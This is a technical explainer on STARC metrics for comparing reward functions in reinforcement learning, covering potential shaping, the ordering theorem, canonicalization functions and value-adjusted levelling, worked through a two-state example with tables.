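# Minimal canonicalization and value-adjusted levelling in STARC reward metrics

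## Reward functions that rank all policies the same way

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A reward function measures the improvement by attaching a number to each step the program takes. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STARC*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. They put each reward function into a standard form, rescale it, and take an ordinary distance between the results. Value-adjusted levelling and minimal canonicalization are the two main ways of doing the first step. The standard form has to remove every difference between two reward functions that doesn't affect which behaviours score better than others, and those differences can be described exactly.

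### Why compare reward functions at all

For many real tasks, it is very hard to write a reward function that never encourages the wrong behaviour. Engineers therefore increasingly use algorithms to infer one from data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours or an expert's demonstrations. They then have to check the learned reward against the intended one, but they can't expect an exact match. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Only some of the differences between the learned and intended rewards will be harmless.

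L2 distance is a poor measure of the mismatch between two reward functions. It treats each function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. The result can be large when the functions rank all policies the same way, and close to zero when they rank them in opposite orders. For example, R and 100R give the same ranking, but the distance between them is 99 times the L2 norm of R. If ε is a tiny positive number, εR and −εR are almost zero distance apart even though they reverse each other's rankings, unless R scores all policies the same.

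Skalse and colleagues also consider two other options and find problems with both. The first is to test the learned reward on held-out data, but a program that optimizes the reward will move into situations unlike those in the test data. The second is to train a program on the learned reward and score the outcome with the intended one. This takes a lot of computation, and when the score is bad, it is hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the training was poor. It also provides no basis for proving theoretical results. Still, the outcome of optimizing the wrong reward is what ultimately matters, and a good distance between rewards should predict it without the training run.

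### Policies and their scores in a two-state example

The usual model of the program's environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ giving the probability of each next state after each action in each state, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. R(s,a,s') is the reward for the transition from state s by action a to next state s'. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The theory assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the program can reach every state (unreachable states can be deleted).

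A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards for a program that follows π, and it satisfies

V^π(s) = expected value of R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s'),

where the expectation runs over the policy's action and the next state. Averaging V^π over the starting states gives J(π), the policy's overall score. J_A means J computed under a reward called A. The ordering of policies is the ranking of all policies by J in a fixed environment.

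Most of what follows can be seen in an environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and go. Stay always keeps the program in its current state, and go always moves it to the other. The discount rate is 1/2, and the program is equally likely to start in either state. Reward A is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 otherwise. Reward B is 1 for any move that ends in state 2; the only possible such moves are going from 1 and staying in 2. Under the policy that always stays, reward A gives state 2 the value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and state 1 the value 0, so J_A for that policy is their average, 1.

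There is a tidier way to get J. The occupancy measure of a policy, written η^π, lists for each transition how often the policy makes it in expectation, with later visits discounted like later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that J is then a dot product:

J(π) = η^π · R.

A policy's expected return J is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward times its expected discounted number of visits. These visit counts, called the occupancy measure, depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so J is linear in the reward. Almost every proof about STARC metrics uses this fact.

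The example has four deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in a given state. "Go/stay" below means go in state 1 and stay in state 2.

| Policy | 1, stay | 1, go | 2, stay | 2, go | J_A | J_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| go/stay | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| stay/go | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| go/go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

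In the second row, the program starts in state 1 half the time and goes at once, which contributes 0.5 to "1, go". It then stays in state 2, which contributes 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.5 to "2, stay". The other half of the time it starts in state 2 and never leaves, which adds another 0.5 × 2 = 1 to "2, stay". Every row adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 2, the total discounted number of steps.

A and B have the same best policy, go/stay, but they rank the other policies differently. Under A, stay/stay is clearly better than go/go, while B scores them equally. Under B, go/go is better than stay/go, but the two are tied at zero under A. Whether A and B are "nearly the same goal" depends on whether one compares only their best policies or, as STARC metrics do, their full rankings.

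The dot product treats a reward function as a vector with one entry per transition. Here the vector has eight entries (two states, two actions, two next states), although only the four transitions in the table ever happen. A norm is a measure of a vector's length that is zero only for the all-zero vector, doubles when the vector doubles, and is no larger for a sum of vectors than the sum of their lengths. L2 is the usual Euclidean length, L1 adds up the absolute values of the entries, and L∞ takes the largest absolute value. With finitely many entries, any two norms are equivalent in the sense that each is at most a constant multiple of the other.

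### Three changes that leave the ranking alone

Potential shaping starts from any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and turns a reward R into

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to address a practical problem. Engineers often add extra rewards during training to guide a program's learning, and some of these rewards had led to well-known bugs in which the program learned the wrong thing. Ng and colleagues traced such bugs to extra rewards that did not have the potential-shaping form.

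Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave give a short argument in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) for why this form preserves the ranking of policies. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the first term of the previous step. The cancelling continues, so after T steps only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return of every path from s₀ drops by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the program does. Every policy's J therefore drops by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states.

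For example, shaping reward A with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 changes the rewards for the four transitions, in the order of the table, from 0, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, −2. The shaped reward looks like a different goal because it gives nothing for staying in state 2, the only transition that A rewarded. But the four policies' scores are now 0, 0.5, −1 and −1, each exactly 1 lower than before, so their ranking is unchanged. Adding the same constant to every transition's reward is shaping with a constant Φ, so it also preserves the ranking.

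This argument does not use the transition function, so potential shaping is safe in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment.

S'-redistribution changes how reward is spread over the possible next states while keeping the expected reward for every state and action the same under the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 3/4 and to another with probability 1/4. Raising the reward on the first transition by 1 and lowering it on the second by 3 leaves the expected reward unchanged. Each policy's score under J also stays the same, because J is an expectation.

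The more drastic case is a transition with probability zero, where S'-redistribution can change the reward arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two-state example is deterministic, so this is the only kind of S'-redistribution it has. Let X be the reward that is 1 on the transition (1, stay, 2), which never happens, and 0 everywhere else. Every policy scores 0 under X, so A and A + 1000X give every policy the same J, but their L2 distance is 1000. Data from the environment contain no impossible transitions, so a learned reward may well have arbitrary values on them, and a distance that counts those values partly measures noise.

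Replacing R(s,a,s') with its average over next states gives a reward that depends only on state and action and has the same J for every policy. Rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution become identical after this replacement. However, Skalse and Abate explain that the replacement is equivalent to the original only under the transition function used to compute the average, so R(s,a,s') is still needed to transfer a reward to an environment with different transitions.

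Positive linear scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant c > 0. This multiplies every J by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking, as with εR and −εR.

### The ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate proved in their 2023 paper that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive linear scaling, applied in any order.

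The "if" half holds because shaping adds a constant to J, redistribution leaves it unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive number. The new J is therefore a positive multiple of the old one plus a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The "only if" half is harder to prove, and Skalse and Abate (2024) give the full argument. Because J is linear in the occupancy measure, two rewards can rank all policies (including randomized ones) identically only if one J is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling one reward removes the multiple, and shaping it removes the constant. The two rewards then give each policy the same score, so their difference gives every policy a score of zero. The last step is to show, by counting dimensions, that every such "zero" reward comes from shaping and redistribution.

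In the two-state example, the space of rewards has eight dimensions, and the occupancy measures span a three-dimensional subspace. That leaves five dimensions of rewards under which every policy scores zero. S'-redistribution supplies four, one for each impossible transition. Potential shaping supplies the fifth, from potentials whose average over the starting states is zero, so Φ(1) = −Φ(2). Together, these account for all such rewards. The general proof uses the same count for arbitrary numbers of states and actions.

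Whether two rewards rank all policies the same way depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate make this explicit when they restate the theorem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where the shaping must use the environment's γ and the redistribution must use its τ. If an attempt to stay in state 1 led to state 2 one time in a hundred, 1000X would give an average reward of 10 per attempt, and A + 1000X would no longer be equivalent to A. The starting distribution doesn't matter as long as the program can reach every state, because rewards that order the policies identically for one starting distribution then do so for all of them.

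A and B from the example rank policies differently, so no combination of the three changes turns one into the other, even though they share a best policy. Having the same best policies is a weaker relation, which Skalse and Abate also characterize, using a broader class of changes that only have to keep the same actions optimal in each state.

### Worst-case regret

The theorem sorts pairs of rewards into equivalent and not equivalent. A distance needs degrees, and the natural unit is the harm done by optimizing the wrong reward. Suppose A is the intended reward and B the learned one. Someone starts with a policy π₁ and moves to a policy π₂ that B ranks at least as high. How much can this cost, as measured by A? The worst-case regret is the largest such loss, as a fraction of the whole range of scores under A:

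worst-case regret = max [J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂)] / [max J_A − min J_A],

where the first maximum runs over all pairs of policies with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁), and the range in the denominator runs over all policies. The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that B permits a move from the best policy under A to the worst. Dividing by the range keeps the number the same when somebody multiplies A by 100. If A scores all policies equally there is no loss to speak of and the fraction is 0/0, so Skalse and colleagues move the range to the other side of their inequalities and never divide by it.

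If two rewards order policies the same way, their worst-case regret is zero. The reverse also holds, provided A does not give every policy the same score. A sensible distance should therefore ignore exactly the three changes in the theorem.

Gleave et al.'s earlier paper *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which proposed the EPIC distance, bounded only the regret between optimal policies. This is the loss under A from using the best policy for B instead of the best policy for A. In the example, that loss is zero because go/stay is best for both A and B. The worst-case regret, however, is 2/3. Moving from stay/stay to go/go keeps the score under B at 1 but lowers the score under A from 1 to 0, out of a range of 1.5, and no other pair of policies gives a larger regret.

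Whether B should have to meet this standard depends on whether training is sure to reach the optimal policy. If it is, as it can be in an environment with two states, B's ranking of two mediocre policies doesn't matter. In a large environment, training usually stops short of the best policy, so the learned reward's ranking of the policies along the way determines which one training ends with. Skalse and colleagues concede that they use "a fairly strong definition of regret" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

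## What a canonicalization function must do

By the ordering theorem, two rewards that rank all policies the same way can differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. A STARC metric removes shaping and redistribution together in its first step and leaves scaling for the next one. The first step uses a canonicalization function c, which takes a reward and returns a reward. Skalse and colleagues require three things of it:

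- c is linear, so c(R₁ + R₂) = c(R₁) + c(R₂), and c(kR) = k·c(R) for any number k.
- c(R) differs from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
- c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

Let the class of R be the set of all rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from R. A canonicalization function picks one member of each class to represent it.

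There is an easy way to pick one in the two-state example. First use shaping to make both "stay" rewards zero, then use redistribution to set the four impossible transitions to zero. Shaping changes the reward for staying in state 1 by γΦ(1) − Φ(1) = −Φ(1)/2, so Φ(1) has to be twice that reward, and the same goes for state 2. Only the two "go" rewards are left, and they become

x = r(1,go) + r(2,stay) − 2r(1,stay) in state 1,

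y = r(2,go) + r(1,stay) − 2r(2,stay) in state 2,

where r(s,a) is the original reward for the transition that action a really causes in state s. Both formulas are weighted sums of the original rewards, so the map is linear.

We call the result the zero-stay form. For A it has x = 1 and y = −2, which matches A on the four possible transitions after the earlier shaping with Φ(2) = 2. For B it has x = 2 and y = −2. The zero-stay form of X is zero everywhere, so A and A + 1000X have the same zero-stay form.

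### Parallel copies of one subspace

Shaping and redistribution each add a term to the reward R, and the set of terms each can add is the same for every R. Redistribution, for instance, can add any reward whose expected value is zero for every state and action.

Let Y be the set of all rewards that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can add, which is also the class of the zero reward. The sum of two potentials is a potential, and the sum of two terms with zero expectation has zero expectation, so the sum of two members of Y is in Y. Any multiple of a member is also in Y, so Y is a linear subspace, a flat set through the origin like a line or a plane. The class of any other reward R is a copy of Y shifted to pass through R. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and by the ordering theorem Y contains exactly the trivial rewards.

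Since R and c(R) are in the same class, c must map them to the same output, so c(c(R)) = c(R). A linear map with this property is a projection. The null space of c, the set of rewards it sends to zero, is exactly Y. Skalse and Abate describe c as a quotient map for this subspace because it maps two rewards to the same output whenever their difference is in Y.

Let Y be the vertical axis of a plane, so that the classes are the vertical lines. Any non-vertical line through the origin crosses each class once and can serve as the image of c, the set of all its outputs. The function c then moves each point up or down to where its class crosses that line. The horizontal line gives the orthogonal projection, which is the minimal canonicalization for the L2 norm, but a tilted line also meets the definition.

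Positive scaling is different because the reward it adds depends on the starting reward. Going from R to 2R, for example, adds R. No linear map c can remove scaling, because c(2R) = 2c(R), which equals c(R) only if c(R) is zero.

### How many dimensions are left

With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward has |S||A||S| entries. For each state and action, redistribution can change the |S| entries as long as one weighted sum of them stays fixed, which leaves |S| − 1 free choices. Over all states and actions, this gives |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions. Shaping adds |S| more, one for each value of Φ.

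The two counts can simply be added if no reward other than zero is both a shaping term and a redistribution term. Skalse and Abate prove this with value functions. A redistribution term has value zero in every state under every policy, while a shaping term has value −Φ(s) in state s. For a reward that is both, Φ must therefore be zero everywhere, and then so is the reward. Subtracting both counts from the total gives the dimension of the image of c:

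|S||A||S| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1).

In the two-state example, the reward space has 8 dimensions, of which 4 come from redistribution, 2 come from shaping and 2 are left over. The earlier count included only one dimension of shaping because it was limited to rewards under which every policy scores exactly zero. Y also includes shaping that changes every policy's score by the same non-zero amount.

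The two leftover dimensions are x and y. In zero-stay form, stay/stay scores 0, go/stay scores x/2, stay/go scores y/2 and go/go scores x + y. For A, these are the same scores as after the earlier shaping. So x and y determine how far each policy scores above or below stay/stay, which is enough to rank the policies.

Similarly, in the general formula each state contributes one number for every action except a reference action. If there is only one action, there is only one policy, and the formula correctly gives zero. In larger environments, c removes nearly all of a reward's dimensions. Skalse and colleagues ran tests in environments with 32 states and 4 actions, where a reward has 4,096 entries and the image of c has 96 dimensions.

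### What fails without each condition

Suppose c isn't linear but still picks one member of each class. For instance, it could use the zero-stay form when the range of J is below 2 and a "zero-go form" otherwise. The zero-go form shapes the two "go" rewards to zero and also sets impossible transitions to zero. Rewards in the same class have the same range, so c uses the same form throughout a class. But A has a range of 1.5 and 2A has a range of 3, so c sends A to a reward of 1 for going from state 1 and −2 for going from state 2, and 2A to a reward of 2 for staying in state 2. These outputs are at right angles, so after division by their L2 lengths they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, even though A and 2A rank all policies identically.

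Linearity prevents this, because c(2A) is then always 2c(A). It also means that for any norm n there is a constant K such that n(c(R)) ≤ K·n(R), so c can enlarge a reward by at most a factor of K. With the zero-stay form and the L∞ norm, K = 4 is enough, since the absolute values of the weights in the formulas for x and y add up to 4. Because c is linear, its image is a finite-dimensional vector space, where any two norms are equivalent. The proofs of the regret bounds rely on this repeatedly.

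The theory could probably do without full linearity, with some effort. If c(kR) = k·c(R) for positive k, the distance is already zero in the right cases. The regret bounds would also need some guarantee that c doesn't jump between nearby rewards.

Dropping the requirement that c(R) stay in the class of R can make c(R) useless as a substitute for R, even when the distances don't change. For example, a map could compute x and y as before but assign them to the impossible transitions (1, stay, 2) and (1, go, 1), with zeros elsewhere. This map is linear and has a separate output for each class. The L2 distances between outputs are the same as with the zero-stay form, because the same two numbers are just in different positions. But every policy scores zero under every output, and applying the map a second time gives zero. More generally, any linear map with null space Y leads to a distance that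 some proper canonicalization also yields, with a suitable norm and metric. The requirement is still valuable because it makes J under c(R) equal to J under R plus a constant, so the regret proofs can work with c(R) directly.

The last condition has two parts. First, equivalent rewards must have the same output. The identity map c(R) = R violates this, even though it is linear and its output is always in the class of R. It gives A and A + 1000X different outputs, which are almost at right angles and about 1.41 apart after each is divided by its L2 length. Second, rewards with the same output must be equivalent. A map that sends every reward to zero violates this because it gives even A and −A the same output. Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the second part holds if c(R) is always in the class of R. When c(R₁) = c(R₂), both rewards are then equivalent to the shared output and so to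 each other.

### Removing only one of the two changes

A function can standardize shaping and leave redistribution in place. Skalse and colleagues define an "EPIC-like" canonicalization as a linear map for which c(R) and R differ by potential shaping, and c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ by potential shaping. "Potential-only canonicalization" is a more descriptive name. In the example, one such map uses shaping to set the "stay" rewards to zero but does not clear the rewards on impossible transitions, so its outputs for A and A + 1000X still differ by 1000X. Its image has 8 − 2 = 6 dimensions, four of which do not affect the ranking of policies in this environment. The map in EPIC is of this kind, and the one in DARD, a later distance by Wulfe and colleagues, also aims to remove only shaping.

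Averaging each reward over next states removes differences due to S'-redistribution but not those due to potential shaping, so a reward function A and a shaped version of A remain different. Value-adjusted levelling also shapes the reward with a value function, which removes both kinds of difference.

### Many functions meet the definition

The environment determines Y, so all canonicalization functions for that environment have the same null space and sort rewards into the same classes. They differ only in which member of each class they output. In the two-dimensional picture, choosing a canonicalization function means choosing which line to draw.

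The zero-stay and zero-go forms are two such choices. A is already in zero-go form, because it gives zero reward for going. The zero-go form of B gives −2/3 for staying in state 1 and 2/3 for staying in state 2, which comes from shaping with Φ(1) = 4/3 and Φ(2) = 2/3. This looks very different from the zero-stay form of B, but under both forms go/stay scores 1 more than stay/stay, and stay/go scores 1 less than stay/stay.

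The choice of canonicalization affects the size of the final distance. The angle between A and B is about 18 degrees in their zero-stay forms and 45 degrees in their zero-go forms. A STARC distance of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which canonicalization produced it.

### From canonicalization to distance

The next step removes positive scaling. Choose a function n that is a norm on the image of c, and define

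s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)) if c(R) is not zero, and s(R) = 0 if it is.

Trivial rewards are not divided, because the division would be 0/0. Every other standardized reward has length 1 under n. In the example, the standardized rewards form a closed curve around the origin, plus the origin. Each point on the curve corresponds to one ranking of all policies, and the origin to a tie between all of them.

Skalse and colleagues compare this to utility functions over a finite set of choices. Two utility functions give the same preferences between all lotteries over the choices exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. We can therefore set the utility of some fixed choice to zero and scale the rest to length 1 without losing information about preferences. Canonicalization corresponds to fixing the zero, and division by n corresponds to fixing the unit. The analogy isn't exact,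 because a lottery can assign any probabilities to the choices, but not every distribution over paths through an environment comes from a policy.

The last step measures the distance between the two standardized rewards:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

Here m has to be an admissible metric, which means that there is a norm p and two positive constants ℓ and u such that

ℓ·p(x − y) ≤ m(x, y) ≤ u·p(x − y)

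for all x and y that m has to compare. It doesn't matter which norm one tries, since all norms are equivalent here. The distance that comes from a norm is always admissible. The angle between x and y also qualifies, if one sets it to zero between the origin and itself and to a right angle between the origin and anything else. The angle works only because the division by n came first: before that step, A and 2A are different vectors with an angle of zero between them.

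With the zero-stay form as c and the L2 norm for both n and m, the recipe gives these results:

| Reward | x, y | L2 length | x, y after division | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −2 | 2.24 | 0.45, −0.89 | 0 |
| A + 1000X | 1, −2 | 2.24 | 0.45, −0.89 | 0 |
| 100A | 100, −200 | 223.6 | 0.45, −0.89 | 0 |
| B | 2, −2 | 2.83 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.32 |
| X | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| −A | −1, 2 | 2.24 | −0.45, 0.89 | 2 |

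A and −A are the maximum distance apart under this metric. X, which ranks all policies equally, is halfway between them. With the zero-go form, the distance from A to B would be 0.77 instead of 0.32. Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance in their standard version so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

### The range of J as a norm

The L2 length of c(R) depends on the choice of c. Another option for n is the range of scores, max J − min J, which is the denominator of worst-case regret. This range is the same for R and c(R), because canonicalization changes J only by a constant. Dividing by it gives every non-trivial reward a range of 1.

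The range isn't a norm on the space of all rewards, because it is zero for X and every other member of Y. Skalse and colleagues prove that it is a norm on the image of c. If a reward in the image has a range of zero, it ranks all policies equally, as the zero reward does, so the ordering theorem puts the two in the same class. The image contains only one member of each class, so the reward must be zero.

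The other properties of a norm hold for all rewards. Multiplying a reward by k multiplies its range by the absolute value of k, since a negative k only swaps the best and worst policies. The range of a sum is at most the sum of the ranges, because no policy's score under R₁ + R₂ can be higher than the sum of the best scores under R₁ and R₂, or lower than the sum of the worst. For example, A has a range of 1.5 and B a range of 2. The range of A + B is 3.5, the most it could be, because go/stay is best and stay/go is worst under both rewards (tied with go/go under A). The range of A − B is only 1.

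### When the distance is zero

All STARC metrics are pseudometrics, meaning they are symmetric, never negative and satisfy the triangle inequality, but different rewards can be at distance zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

Suppose the rankings agree. The ordering theorem implies that R₂ is in the same class as kR₁ for some k > 0, so c(R₂) = k·c(R₁). Dividing by n cancels k, so the standardized rewards are identical. Conversely, suppose the distance is zero. Since m is a metric, s(R₁) = s(R₂). Either both are zero, in which case both rewards tie all policies, or c(R₁) is a positive multiple of c(R₂). In the second case, c(R₁) and c(R₂) rank policies identically, and so do R₁ and R₂, because each canonicalized reward ranks policies as its original does.

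A much cruder distance, equal to 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 otherwise, would pass the same test. Under that distance, a reward that differs from A by a millionth on one possible transition could be as far from A as −A is. Admissibility excludes this because m can be at most u times the norm of the difference between two standardized rewards, so m must shrink to zero as they approach each other.

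## Value-adjusted levelling

The zero-stay form shapes a reward until the policy that always stays earns nothing at any step. Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) extends this idea to any policy in any environment. Skalse and colleagues give it as their first and simplest example of a canonicalization function. For a fixed policy π, VAL turns a reward R into

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

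where the expectation runs over next states S' drawn from τ(s,a), and V^π is the value function of π under R itself.

### The formula in steps

Start by fixing a policy. In the two-state example, let π be the uniform policy, which chooses stay or go with probability 1/2 each.

Then find V^π. Its definition gives one linear equation per state, so in a small environment ordinary linear algebra yields the exact answer. Under reward A, a random action earns 0 on average in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. After one random action the program is equally likely to be in either state, so the discounted future is worth the same from both:

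V^π(1) = 0 + (V^π(1) + V^π(2))/4,

V^π(2) = 1/2 + (V^π(1) + V^π(2))/4.

Adding the two equations shows that the values sum to 1, so V^π(1) = 1/4 and V^π(2) = 3/4.

The next step is to shape the reward with V^π as the potential. The reward for staying in state 2 changes from 1 to 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 − 3/4 = 5/8. The reward for going from state 2 changes from 0 to 1/2 × 1/4 − 3/4 = −5/8. In state 1, the shaped rewards are −1/8 for staying and 1/8 for going.

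The last step replaces each shaped reward with its average over next states. In a deterministic environment, this average is the shaped reward of the one transition that can happen. The impossible transition with the same state and action gets the same value, so the shaped reward of each of the four possible transitions appears twice among the eight output entries.

"Levelling" refers to the averaging, which makes the reward equal across next states, and "value-adjusted" refers to the shaping with V^π.

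These are the results for the rewards in the running example:

| Reward | V^π(1), V^π(2) | 1, stay | 1, go | 2, stay | 2, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4, 3/4 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | −5/8 |
| A shaped with Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 2 | 1/4, −5/4 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | −5/8 |
| A + 1000X | 1/4, 3/4 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 | −5/8 |
| B | 1, 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| X | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rewards rank all policies the same way and have the same output. X is nonzero only on a transition that never happens, so its value function and output are both zero.

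### Why VAL meets the three conditions

Value-adjusted levelling is linear because V^π is linear in the reward and the other operations in the formula are additions, subtractions and averages, which are also linear. For each state s, let v_s be the vector of discounted expected visits to each transition when the program starts in s and follows π. Then V^π(s) = v_s · R, just as J is the dot product of the occupancy measure and R. The vector v_s depends on the policy and the environment but not on R. In the example, a program that starts in state 1 makes 0.75 discounted visits to each of the two possible transitions from state 1 and 0.25 to each of those from state 2, so under A, V^π(1) = 0.25 × 1 = 1/4.

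The output is also in the same class as R. The terms −V^π(s) + γV^π(s') are potential shaping with V^π as the potential. Averaging the shaped reward over next states preserves its expected value for every state and action, so this step is an S'-redistribution.

It remains to show that equivalent rewards have the same output. Suppose first that R₂ comes from R₁ by shaping with Φ. Shaping lowers every return from s by Φ(s), so

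V₂^π(s) = V₁^π(s) − Φ(s).

Substituting this into the formula for R₂ gives

R₁(s,a,S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − [V₁^π(s) − Φ(s)] + γ[V₁^π(S') − Φ(S')].

The Φ(s) terms cancel, and so do the γΦ(S') terms. This leaves the expression for R₁, so c(R₂) = c(R₁). In the table, shaping lowered the value of state 2 from 3/4 to −5/4, a drop of 2, which is the value Φ assigns to that state.

Skalse and colleagues prove only this case, but the proof for S'-redistribution is short. Let R₂ = R₁ + Z, where Z has an expected value of zero for every state and action. The value function of Z is then zero in every state, so V^π is the same for both rewards. The expression inside the expectation changes only by Z, which disappears when the expectation is taken.

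The converse, that rewards with the same output are equivalent, follows because each reward is equivalent to its own output.

The average has to include γV^π(S') as well as the reward. Averaging only R and then adding γV^π(s') − V^π(s) for the particular next state s' would still give a result that is linear in R and in the right class. But A and the shaped version of A would get different outputs on the impossible transition (1, stay, 2), because the average uses Φ(1) = 0 while the value function contributes Φ(2) = 2. Omitting the averaging gives a potential-only canonicalization.

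### The output is an advantage function

The formula has a familiar meaning in reinforcement learning. Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected discounted total reward of taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')].

Subtracting V^π(s) from Q^π(s, a) gives the VAL output. In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues define Q^π − V^π as the advantage function of π. It measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. For example, under reward A, staying in state 2 once and then acting at random is worth 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 11/8. Acting at random from the start is worth 3/4, so the advantage of staying is 5/8.

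This also explains why shaping has no effect. Skalse and Abate show that shaping with Φ lowers both Q^π(s,a) and V^π(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same.

In each state, the advantages weighted by π's action probabilities average to zero, because V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) under the same weights. With the uniform policy, the entries for stay and go in each state are therefore equal and opposite. Every output in the example has the form (−p, p, q, −q), where p = 1/8 and q = 5/8 for A, and p = q = 1/2 for B.

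The image of VAL is the set of rewards that don't depend on the next state and that average to zero over π's actions in every state. Every such reward is in the image because following π earns zero on average in every state, so V^π is zero and the formula returns the reward unchanged. A reward that doesn't depend on the next state has |S||A| free entries, and the zero averages impose one constraint per state. The image therefore has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as the image of any canonicalization function must.

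V^π is also the only potential that makes the expected reward of π zero in every state. Setting the expected value of R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) under π to zero and solving for Φ(s) gives the equation that defines V^π, which has a single solution. VAL can therefore be described without mentioning values, as shaping the reward so that the expected reward of π is zero in every state and then averaging over next states.

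Under a VAL output c(R), a policy's score is its original score minus that of π, because shaping with V^π lowers every policy's J by the average of V^π over the starting states, which is J(π). A policy therefore has a positive score if it does better than π. Under A, the uniform policy scores 1/2, so the scores of stay/stay, go/stay, stay/go and go/go fall from 1, 1.5, 0 and 0 to 0.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the visits in each policy's occupancy measure by the entries (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8) and summing gives the same four scores.

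### One policy for every reward

VAL must be computed with the same policy π for every reward being compared. If we used the uniform policy for A and the always-stay policy for the shaped version of A, the outputs on the four possible transitions would be (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8) and (0, 1, 0, −2). Once each is divided by its L2 norm, they would be 0.80 apart, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically.

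A less arbitrary idea is to use each reward's own optimal policy. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, so they would get the same output, and each output would still be in its reward's class. Skalse and Abate proved a closely related theorem about "Boltzmann-rational" policies, which model imperfect experts who choose an action more often the larger its advantage under optimal play. Two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so the advantages under optimal play identify a reward's class.

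But this map isn't linear. The best policy for A is go/stay, and its advantages under A are (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). For −A, the best policies are those that never stay in state 2, and the advantages are (0, 0, −1, 0). A linear map would give (1/2, 0, 0, 3/2), the negative of the output for A. The two outputs are instead at right angles, so rewards with reversed rankings are 1.41 apart under the L2 distance, when they should be at the maximum of 2. Finding the optimal policy for every reward would also require much of the computation that a distance between rewards is meant to avoid.

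The same restriction applies in large environments, where a neural network has to approximate V^π. Skalse and colleagues specify that the network should learn the values of π while π stays fixed. Ordinary training would also improve the policy, changing it differently for each reward.

### Which policy to use

The proof works for any fixed policy, however bad it is at the task. The policy doesn't have to visit every state or try every action, because V^π(s) is defined by starting in s and following the policy, and Q^π(s,a) by starting in s, taking action a once, and then following the policy. For the same reason, VAL doesn't depend on the distribution over starting states.

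VAL gives the same numbers on possible transitions as the zero-stay form when π is always-stay, and as the zero-go form when π is always-go. It differs from these two earlier canonicalization functions only on impossible transitions, where they assign zero and VAL repeats the number for the possible transition.

The choice of π changes the outputs considerably:

| Policy π | Output for A | Output for B | Angle between them | K |
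|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | −1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8 | −1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | 34° | 1.25 |
| always stay | 0, 1, 0, −2 | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 18° | 4 |
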